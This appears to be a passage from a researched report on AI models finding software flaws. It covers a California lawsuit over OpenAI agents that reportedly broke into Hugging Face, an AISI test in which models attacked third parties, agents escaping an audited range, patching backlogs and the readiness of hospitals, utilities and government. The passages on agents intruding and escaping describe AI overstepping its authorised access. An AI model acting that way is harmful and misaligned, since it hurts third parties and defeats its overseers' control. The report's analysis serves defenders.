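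The fines may matter little. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, but other ways of counting could produce a far larger sum. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and wants a court to order the company to change those practices, which could cost it much more.

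OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. The company had also said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems. The AISI incident supports Pusateri's point about other labs. But OpenAI could have prepared for a problem that the whole industry knows about, so his reply may help Bonta argue that the harm was foreseeable.

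### Intent, and how to divide the fault

California has brought a civil case with two claims, neither of which depends on what the agents intended. A criminal case would be much harder. The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised.

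These laws fit the espionage campaign because its operators chose their targets and knew they had no permission. It makes no legal difference that Claude did most of the hands-on work. Prosecuting the operators is difficult in practice, because a state that sponsors hackers is unlikely to hand them over.

A company's criminal guilt normally depends on what its people intended or knew, and nobody has shown that any OpenAI employee chose Hugging Face as a target or knew about the attack while it was happening. The agents' written reasoning contains something like intent and knowledge, but an agent is not a legal person. Prosecutors could argue that staff were reckless, but the offences that cover unauthorised access usually require someone to have sought that access deliberately. Treating the agents' reasoning as the company's own state of mind would close this gap, though it would also make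 companies criminally liable for behaviour they had honestly tried to prevent.

Civil law offers an easier way to assign responsibility. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and it can divide the damages among several parties. One common principle puts most of the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

OpenAI was probably responsible in the Hugging Face case. It had both trained the model, as developer, and decided how to run it, as deployer. It could have left the tests switched off after 5 July, though this would have caused some delay. In the AISI incident, the roles were separate. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models that attacked third parties, while AISI had opened the internet connection and left the rules vague. AISI could have fixed its part in an afternoon, but only the developers could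 change how the models behave everywhere else.

The software maker JFrog sold a product with serious flaws. Customers could reasonably expect the company to look for them, and a model might have helped. But JFrog could not have patched the flaw that the agents used on 8 July, because OpenAI had reported only an earlier one, on 6 July.

Hugging Face bears some responsibility too, because its systems had flaws. But the agents first got in through passwords that its users had left exposed on the internet. Hugging Face's own credentials and production database, which KQED compared to a bank's vault, were not left in the open. Weak security doesn't excuse a break-in, but a court may reduce the damages a careless victim can recover.

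The victim's share of the responsibility matters most when the attacker is a criminal whom no court can reach, because the victim then bears the loss unless it can recover money from the AI company or the software maker. The hospital with the vulnerable file-transfer program would have a weak case against either of them if it had ignored a patch for a year. Its case would be much stronger if the exploit had arrived within hours of the patch's release, before its technicians could reasonably have installed the patch.

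## Can defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them?

A model that finds flaws quickly could help either attackers or defenders more, depending on how thoroughly each side searches and how long repairs take.

### What happens when both sides search harder

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In their model, a small increase in investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, applies this result to AI.

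Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find some of them at random. Attackers can use a flaw only if defenders haven't found it. If there are N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, attackers can expect A × (N − D) / N usable flaws. When each side finds one, attackers can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the two sides will rarely find the same one. When each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. When each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and when each finds all ten, none are usable. So as a tool improves both sides' searching, the program becomes less safe at first and then safer.

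This is the main theoretical reason to expect defenders to win eventually. But the model assumes that programmers add no new flaws, and that a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. In the hospital's case, attackers can still exploit the flaw in the file-transfer program until the program's maker writes a patch and the technicians install it.

### How often two searches find the same flaw

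Defenders can repair a flaw that attackers have found only if they find it too, so a lot depends on how often both sides find the same flaws. Two studies from 2017, before AI models could search for flaws, gave very different estimates of how often this happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for the think tank RAND, examined exploits from a private research group. The group developed 207 of them between 2002 and 2016, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. CyberScoop reports that other people had discovered only 0.87 percent of the underlying flaws after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years.

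*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead examined more than 2,600 flaws in the records of software makers and an open-source project. More than one party had independently found 12.7 percent of them. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android phones. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. One well-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within a few days of each other.

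The estimates probably differ because the studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from specialists who had picked them for their value in an attack, while many of those in *Taking Stock* came from people searching the same popular products to earn rewards. Neither study directly measured how many flaws were known to both criminals and defenders. If RAND's figures are closer to the truth for serious attackers, then before AI, defenders rarely fixed a flaw that an attacker already knew about.

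Shared models should make overlap more common. Two people who give the same model the same code are likely to get some of the same results, even if one of them is a criminal. Some evidence suggests this is already happening among defenders. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, more than a fifth of its 7,349 entries and up from two duplicates in early September. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

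The one-fifth figure isn't directly comparable with the rates from 2017. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, which partly explains the sudden rise, and some duplicates may have come from its own repeated scans.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how late repairs change the theory. Suppose there are N = 1,000 flaws in the software that a country uses. Attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders independently find a share *d*. For a share *L* of the flaws that defenders find, the repair comes too late to stop attackers who know about the same flaw. Attackers can then use every flaw that only they have found, plus the shared ones that defenders repair too late:

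usable flaws = N·a·(1 − d) + N·a·d·L

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, attackers find 40 percent of them, defenders independently find 60 percent, and 70 percent of repairs come too late. Attackers can then exploit 160 flaws that defenders missed and 168 that defenders found but repaired too late, or 328 in all.

| Change | Attackers find (*a*) | Defenders find (*d*) | Late repairs (*L*) | Usable flaws |
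|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 70% | 328 |
| Defenders search better | 40% | 80% | 70% | 304 |
| Half as many late repairs | 40% | 60% | 35% | 244 |
| Both sides search better | 60% | 90% | 70% | 438 |

Raising the defenders' share from 60 to 80 percent removes only 24 usable flaws, because most of the extra repairs come too late. Halving the share of late repairs removes 84 usable flaws. More overlap would help less than that. If similar models led defenders to find 90 percent of the flaws that attackers find, instead of 60 percent, 292 would remain usable.

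Late repairs can also undo the result that favors defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If both sides find all 1,000 flaws, attackers have none left to exploit when every repair is in time, but 700 when 70 percent of repairs are late. When the two sides search equally well and more than half of repairs come too late, better searching by both always gives attackers more flaws to exploit.

The example's biggest omission is that a published patch reveals the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out the flaw from what changed. In the starting case, defenders find 360 flaws that attackers have missed. If attackers learn a quarter of these from the patches and exploit them before users install the patches, they gain another 90 and have 418 in total. Increasing *d* to 80 percent would then raise the total slightly, to 424. Defenders would still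 have a reason to search, because attackers can use an unrepaired flaw for years but lose one revealed by a patch as users install the patch.

The example also treats all flaws alike, although a flaw in a browser matters more than one in a program with a hundred users. It leaves out all defences other than repair, such as separating the hospital's file server from its patient records.

### What became of Anthropic's findings

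The best public data on repair comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, and a post on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026) preserves some earlier figures.

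| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Over five months, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day during that period, and the maintainers released about three patches a day.

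In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days it gives maintainers before publishing a flaw, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have now passed for everything it had reported by then. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60 percent of them would have no known patch. Some of the unpatched reports may be mistaken or describe flaws that a maintainer sees no need to fix, so the true failure rate may be lower. But overload now looks like a better explanation than lack of time.

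Human review causes delays even earlier in the process. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws. They judged 6,009 valid, but only 1,862 flaws had reached maintainers after such a review. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed flaws, and some turn out to be duplicates. It sent the other 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without this independent check, and warns that some may describe flaws that don't exist.

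VulnCheck reads the figures more harshly, counting 217 fixes, only 15 of them after early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German site about AI, attributes the gap between 217 and 629 to different definitions. The 217 are entries that the ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every patch that a maintainer has released, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic's report. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repair. The ledger can also be badly out of date. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) points out that Anthropic left it unchanged from May until about September.

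VulnCheck has a stronger case when it doubts Anthropic's figure that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are valid. As KIberblick notes, this rate covers only about 17 percent of all findings, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. The rate shows that few of the findings firms reviewed described nonexistent flaws, but not how many of the models' reports are worth a maintainer's time.

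### Companies that repair their own code

Companies in Glasswing report much larger numbers. In May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By October, Anthropic was claiming that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners had patched, which is the most important number for judging whether defenders can keep up.

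In June, the security expert Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has since published many more details about the open-source flaws, but outsiders still can't check the partners' results. It is reasonable to keep unpatched flaws secret, but that doesn't explain why the total number of patches is missing, since publishing it wouldn't help attackers.

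There is better evidence that some companies repair flaws quickly. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Anthropic sells a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. It reported on 22 May that customers had used the tool with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

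The difference probably has little to do with the models. An employee who fixes the company's own code knows the program, can test the fix and needs no permission from outside the firm. An open-source maintainer gets the report from a stranger and may work on the project in their spare time. The companies also chose to look for flaws when they had people ready to fix them.

### AI-written patches

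AI can speed up confirming flaws, patching them and testing the patches, as well as finding the flaws. Using AI, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, and its team considered the false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers. A model can propose a patch, test it, and then attack the patched version to check whether the flaw is gone. Using AI for each step saves some of the skilled labour that makes repair slow.

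AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, however. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode that supports this, and quotes a finding that AI introduced something risky in roughly 44 percent of code-generation tasks. That figure covers AI-written code in general, so it is weak evidence about a patch of a few lines that someone has reviewed. It is still a good reason to keep a reviewer. If a patch closes one flaw and opens another, attackers can learn about both by reading it.

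Review is also the step AI has helped with least in open-source software. A maintainer has to be sure that a change won't break the program for users whose set-ups the tests don't cover, and is responsible for the change afterwards. In the worked example, AI-written patches lower *L* only if someone accepts them and users install them.

### The load on volunteer maintainers

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes AI-written bug reports improving from "mostly slop" to high quality. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. But maintainers need more time to deal with a good report than an obviously bad one, which they can delete after a glance.

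The maintainers of curl have had a worse experience than this progress suggests. In May, they spent hours checking five findings from Mythos Preview, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. Curl has since published 34 more reports from Anthropic. Its maintainers had assessed 25 of them, rejecting 19 and accepting six as low-severity flaws, according to VulnCheck. These reports came through Anthropic's opt-in scanner, which sends findings without human review. The share of real flaws is probably higher in projects whose code has been searched less thoroughly than curl's, but those projects may also have fewer people to check the reports.

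Exaggerated severity ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide which flaws to fix first. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the page inviting projects to join the new service, acknowledges that many are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified serious reports. This leaves out the projects that most need help. A project with one tired volunteer can't use free, unreviewed reports, and attackers can scan its code without its permission.

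KIberblick runs a much smaller search and has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80 percent of them. It credits the checking it does before sending reports to maintainers. The average number of reports per project can't explain the difference in fix rates, since it is eight for KIberblick and seven and a half for Anthropic. But KIberblick is describing its own success, it may have picked more responsive projects, and a few large projects may receive most of Anthropic's reports. The comparison supports more checking before reporting, but that takes skilled labour, which Anthropic says it can't find enough of.

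### The strain on coordinated disclosure

By convention, the software industry publishes a flaw 90 days after someone finds it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Both delays depend on attackers not learning of the flaw in the meantime. RAND estimated that outsiders find less than 1 percent of flaws within 90 days, which made the 90-day delay look safe. If attackers and defenders now use similar models, 90 days of secrecy protects users less. A shorter deadline would put more pressure on maintainers who already can't meet the current one, and more flaws would become public without a patch.

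The 45 days are meant to give users time to install the patch. But in open-source software the patch is public from the start, and a model can read the changed lines and suggest what flaw they fix. Holding back the written description therefore mainly hinders attackers who don't have a good model.

Some projects are already changing how they handle reports of flaws. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports. Public posts let more volunteers help sort the reports and make duplicates easier to spot, but they also show attackers each flaw before there is a patch. That risk may be acceptable for minor flaws, but attackers sometimes combine several of them into a serious attack, and maintainers can misjudge severity.

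### From a patch to a protected system

Anthropic's dashboard counts a patch once a maintainer has released it, but doesn't show how many systems have installed it. In the worked example, most of *L* may arise after the patch is released, a period Anthropic's data doesn't cover.

Before AI could help, a skilled team took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after the discovery of a usable flaw, according to RAND's data. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. The typical wait is longer, because that average can include only the flaws already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported by then. Installing a patch then takes weeks to months, Just Security estimates. Even at the old speed, an attacker who started from the patch would often have finished before many users installed it. If a model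 cuts the 22 days to a few hours, nearly all users are exposed for a while, including careful ones.

In late October, attackers were already exploiting a flaw in the compression software Brotli while users of Node.js, a popular system for running web servers, were being told to install the patched versions immediately, Zorz (2026) reported in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*. Nothing suggests that the attackers needed AI.

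Technicians also have to learn which patches matter. Their main public reference is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each published flaw a number. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new records in 2026 by 9 November, or about 300 a day. No hospital's technicians can read them all, so they depend on software and other people's severity ratings to pick out the few that affect their systems.

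The list is also incomplete. Of the 97 patches that Anthropic knew of in May, nine had neither a CVE number nor an advisory on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code. Fixing a flaw without announcing it saves the maintainer time and avoids drawing attention to the flaw. But attackers can still find it by reading the code changes, and technicians who rely on the list won't learn that the update is urgent.

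### A safer future and a dangerous transition

Only two of the 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic describe flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger is overstated. One flaw was in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program much like the hospital's, and the other was in Ghost, a system for publishing websites.

Two in 442 is well below the 5 to 6 percent that Just Security gives for flaws in general. But many of these records are only a few months old, and victims don't always discover which flaw an attacker used. More importantly, the list covers only flaws that Anthropic found and reported, so it leaves out any that a criminal group uses a model to find and then keeps secret. The low rate is therefore mild evidence that coordinated disclosure still works, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the flaws attackers find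 themselves.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to expect a dangerous transition. Because skilled labour is scarce, attackers have so far had to choose between focusing on a few valuable targets and launching crude attacks on everybody. An AI agent can tailor its attack to each of thousands of targets, and the attacker can make money even if most attempts fail. If an attempt costs $200 (somewhat more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy) and a successful one brings in $50,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in 250 attempts.

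This would hurt small and neglected systems most. Writing an exploit used to take about the same effort whether ten organisations or ten million used the program, so attackers concentrated on popular software. A clinic with an obscure booking system had some protection because attacking it wasn't worth the trouble. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to remove that protection. They wrote in February that agents might not routinely discover zero-days. Models have since done so, which strengthens their argument.

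They conclude that defenders should build offensive agents, confine them to audited cyber ranges and use the lessons to train purely defensive ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even AI tools built for defence may shift the balance in unpredictable ways. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, so an audited range also looks like weaker protection than it did in February.

The argument that defenders will have the advantage in the long run depends mostly on fixing flaws before software is released. A company can run the best model on its code and repair the flaws it finds before attackers have a copy to study. Nobody then has to install a patch, and attackers can't learn about the flaw from one. Companies also know their own code, can afford to search all of it and can choose when to release it. For this reason, Anthropic expects models of this kind to make software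 far more secure, but it concedes that the period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly "presents new risks".

Both arguments can be right because they are about different software. A browser maker that checks new code with a model and updates its users automatically may already be gaining on attackers. The hospital's file-transfer program is older, its maker is smaller, and someone has to install each patch by hand. AI could also slow the improvement by helping programmers write much more code than anyone checks, with new flaws in it.

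The length of the transition is hard to estimate. If Anthropic stopped reporting open-source flaws today, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the current backlog at their present pace of about three patches a day. Better tools and paid help could raise that pace a lot, and many of the reports may not need a patch. But Anthropic is still reporting flaws, and thousands of its findings are still waiting for review.

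*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence whatever the answer. This is sensible advice for choosing what to fund, and the worked example suggests funding faster repair before more searching for flaws. It is less helpful for deciding when to release a model, because a delay of a few months is worthwhile only if defenders are catching up. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* stresses, more investment also favours defenders only where they invest. Old equipment that nobody can patch, and organisations that can't afford to replace it, may stay in the dangerous phase long after software companies have left it.

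## Are essential services and public institutions prepared?

The hospital's technicians can't speed up the supplier's patch for the file-transfer program, but they can limit the damage if they know which servers run the program, take those servers off the internet, notice an intruder early and keep the wards open while the records system is down.

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their cyber risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency wants them to ask whether they know which of their systems are exposed to the internet, maintain them fast enough, can detect suspicious activity, and can isolate and recover them. Applied to a whole organisation, these questions imply that it is ready if it knows what it runs, can update or isolate it, can detect an intruder, and can keep working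 and recover when systems fail.

### How to measure readiness

An outsider can measure all four. To test the first, an auditor compares the hospital's list of machines and programs with a scan of its network. To test the second, the auditor counts the days between a patch's release and its last installation, and checks that anything that can't be patched is cut off from the internet. A red team can test detection by timing how long someone takes to notice and respond to a mock attack. To test recovery, the hospital can switch off its records system for a day, see how many patients the staff can treat using paper records, and time how long it takes to restore the data from backups.

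Technicians can't patch or monitor a server they have forgotten about, so both tasks depend on keeping track of every system. Being able to recover from an attack partly makes up for weakness elsewhere, although no backup can undo the theft of patient records.

Organisations' own survey answers are poor evidence of how prepared they are. They can't report servers they have forgotten, and those that can't detect intruders will report few intrusions, so some of the least prepared can look like the safest. Surveys of people who don't run the systems are weaker evidence still. Kelly (2026), in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, reported on a survey in which British MPs warned that the country was unprepared, after a House of Lords committee had criticised the government's preparations. Such warnings may help to win money for security, but few MPs have examined the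 systems themselves.

### An audit of central government

Some of the best evidence comes from the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog. It relies partly on independent assessments of 58 critical IT systems in government departments, completed by August 2024. The findings cover all four abilities:

| Ability | What the auditors found in 2024 |
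|---|---|
| Knowing what one runs | Low maturity in asset management, the upkeep of a list of systems |
| Updating or isolating it | At least 228 "legacy" systems, and no knowledge of how vulnerable they were |
| Detecting an intruder | Low maturity in monitoring |
| Working on and recovering | Low maturity in response planning |

A legacy system is too old for its owner to easily update or support. The 58 systems weren't a random sample, so we can't infer from them how the average government system would do. But departments had more reason to protect these systems than most others, so the rest were probably not in much better shape.

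The audit is also two years old. Departments have had time to improve since then, and attackers have gained much better tools.

### Hospitals

A real attack shows how well an organisation can keep working, which is difficult to learn from a questionnaire. In June 2024, attackers hit a company that provides blood tests and other pathology services to hospitals in south-east London. The attack forced two NHS trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to *UK government faces growing cyber threat*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution.

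Even if the trusts had patched every computer they owned, they could still have lost those appointments. Hospitals therefore have to treat their suppliers as part of their own operations and plan for losing them. We can't tell from one attack how a typical hospital would cope, but the attackers did this much damage before models like Mythos Preview existed.

Recovery can also take far longer than the attack. Attackers hit the British Library in October 2023. By early 2025, the library had spent £600,000 rebuilding its services and expected to spend many times more.

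### Water and power

Water and power companies have particular trouble with updates. A pump controller can stay in service for decades, and updating it may mean stopping the plant. These companies depend more on isolating their equipment, so any that is reachable from the internet is a bad sign.

*Cybersecurity Concerns Related to Drinking Water Systems*, a 2024 report by the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), found critical or high-risk flaws in 97 of 1,062 water systems scanned from the outside. Those 97 systems served about 26.6 million people. The scan didn't rely on utilities to report their own flaws, but it can't show whether a utility would notice an intruder or could run its pumps by hand. The scanned systems served about 180,000 people each on average, so the results are also weak evidence about small-town utilities, which usually have fewer staff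 to fix problems.

In August 2026, US agencies warned of an "active threat" to essential services from attackers using AI-generated exploit scripts (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says hostile states are behind 75 percent of cyber attacks on UK infrastructure, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI. A state may prefer to stay hidden in a power company's network until a crisis, so detection matters more there than in a business that mainly fears ransom demands.

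The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale. Because the flaws are known, operators could in principle patch or isolate many of those systems before then. They have about enough time to plan and carry out one large replacement project.

A RUSI commentary predicts that human attackers will keep an advantage in operations on physical equipment if both sides have similar AI tools. That may protect utilities somewhat for now, but I wouldn't count on it lasting, since Mythos Preview has already completed AISI's industrial control range.

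### Banks

Banking is probably the best prepared of these sectors, because banks have money, round-the-clock security teams and supervisors who test them. The Bank of England runs a scheme called CBEST, in which hired attackers try to break into important financial firms' live systems. This shows directly whether a firm can detect an attack, which a questionnaire can't do. But supervisors keep individual banks' results confidential, so the public can't verify much of the sector's readiness.

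RUSI's commentary notes that Reuters and the Financial Times reported concern about Mythos Preview's implications for banks, financial regulators and the global banking system after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. That concern doesn't show whether supervisors changed anything. One obvious change would be to require more frequent testing. EU rules require the most important financial firms to undergo a realistic mock attack at least every three years, so a bank could comply fully even if its last test predates Mythos Preview.

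### Local government and the agency it relies on

Local authorities run many essential services with few security staff, so they depend heavily on outside help. In the United States, much of this help comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which warns operators of essential services about threats and helps them respond. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked whether staff cuts had weakened this help (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). Greig reports that industry leaders and state and local officials have told one senator of "reduced responsiveness and support". These leaders and officials have an interest in getting the support back, and their complaints don't measure how many towns could detect an attack.

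The staffing figures are firmer. Nearly 1,000 people, or almost a third of CISA's workforce, have left since President Trump took office in January 2025. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* puts the remaining staff at about 2,200, compared with 3,400 authorised posts and a new target of 2,800.

CISA is trying to rebuild, and in September it had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them joined and nobody else left, the agency would have about 2,450 people, still 350 short of the lower target.

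The plans for CISA's staff and budget seem inconsistent. Its acting director wants to hire 300 people, while the president's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 posts. The president's plan would leave CISA with slightly more than $2 billion, down from roughly $3 billion at the start of the administration, CyberScoop reports. House Republicans drafted a smaller cut, to $2.4 billion, with $31 million for hiring in the most important positions, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*.

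Republicans say the cuts remove redundant contracts, positions and programmes. That may be true of some cuts, and headcount doesn't measure how well an agency works. But one of the people who left was the person most responsible for a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. Unlike a bank with its own security team, a small clinic or water utility may have no way other than such warnings to learn that someone is in its network.

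Members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office, the federal government's auditor, to examine the effects of the cuts at CISA. For now, there is good evidence that the agency has lost capacity, but only anecdotal evidence of how this has harmed the places it serves.

### The shortage of skilled workers

Britain hasn't cut its cyber agency in the same way, but it also struggles to recruit. One in three cyber security roles in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. In several departments, more than half the roles were vacant. The auditors called skills gaps the biggest risk to building resilience.

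The NCSC managed 430 incidents in the year to August 2024 and judged 89 of them nationally significant. Responding to incidents leaves it less time to help other organisations prevent them.

These figures cover government, where pay is often lower than in private firms, so they may overstate the shortage elsewhere. They also describe the labour market before AI could do much of the work. If models can take over enough of it, a department with unfilled jobs might catch up.

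### The British government's trial

In June 2026 the British government tested this idea on its own code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to look for flaws. They found 407 and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per flaw.

One serious flaw was in the automation behind a key digital service. When someone posted a specially written comment on a proposed code change, the automation ran part of the comment as a command. An outsider could have used this to steal passwords and perhaps tamper with the code. A comment bypassed the automation's protection against proposals from unknown contributors.

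The teams repaired every critical flaw and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407 flaws. Their record is much better than that of open-source maintainers, probably because the government, like Mozilla, was repairing its own code.

The £13,000 doesn't include the cost of staff, and in one team a person checked every line of the results. The centre found that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and that weak filtering pushed the work onto security teams that were already stretched. It concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing". A department with a third of its security posts empty can easily afford the tokens but may not have enough staff to check the results and fix the flaws.

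The trial also began with some of the easiest material, public code that the teams could share with an AI company with little extra review. They didn't search the 228 legacy systems, some of which may run on code that no current employee understands. A second phase will extend to private code. *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) describes a larger plan, called Cyber Shield, under which AI agents would identify flaws in legacy systems and help coordinate repairs nationally.

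Many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code when used within a good process, which should encourage organisations without access to the newest models. Where that holds, lacking someone to review the results harms a hospital or council more than waiting for the best model does.

### What established controls can stop

Some experts think the alarm has gone too far. In September, Johnson (2026) gathered several of their arguments in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people were using cyber security as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, dismissed the fear that a top model could copy itself across the internet, because such a model needs specialised machines found almost exclusively in data centres.

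Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, persist or escape law enforcement.

These are good objections to predictions of catastrophe, but they are less reassuring about the hospital, which would be in serious trouble long before anyone took over the internet. Tait's point isn't reassuring about the hospital either, because a criminal can rent a model that hasn't escaped.

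The sceptics' more useful claim is that familiar security measures can control most of the danger. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, agrees, and its *Frontier AI* (2026) calls effective security controls the best line of defence against flaws that AI uncovers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's NCSC said in March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In early November, according to Martin, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, however, they reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

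Zero Energy partly supports this claim. Good preventive controls didn't stop either Astra model, but nobody was monitoring the network. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable and warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. An organisation that notices the intruder and cuts off the affected machines within an hour may well be fine.

Many organisations have never applied the controls. In 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of US drinking-water law. Some still used default passwords or hadn't removed former employees' access. The inspected utilities may not be typical. In the British audit, the weak points included monitoring, which the NCSC's reassurance depends on.

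The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into the networks of some British organisations, particularly those that fall short of two official standards. One of these is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. Holding the certificate is no longer enough to show that an organisation is protected, because Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to install serious security updates, while the NCSC now wants internet-facing systems patched within hours.

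### What an organisation can do in weeks

Few hospitals can patch their systems within hours. Disconnecting systems from the internet is much faster, and the NCSC puts it first. It advises organisations to remove internet access from any system that doesn't need it and to put many of the remaining systems behind a login. It also advises them to plan to replace or remove any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an attacker may already be inside.

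If the hospital disconnects its file-transfer server, the server can't receive scans from other clinics, and someone may have to carry discs between buildings. The technicians could instead allow connections only from clinics they know, which would keep out most strangers but not an attacker who has already broken into one of those clinics' networks.

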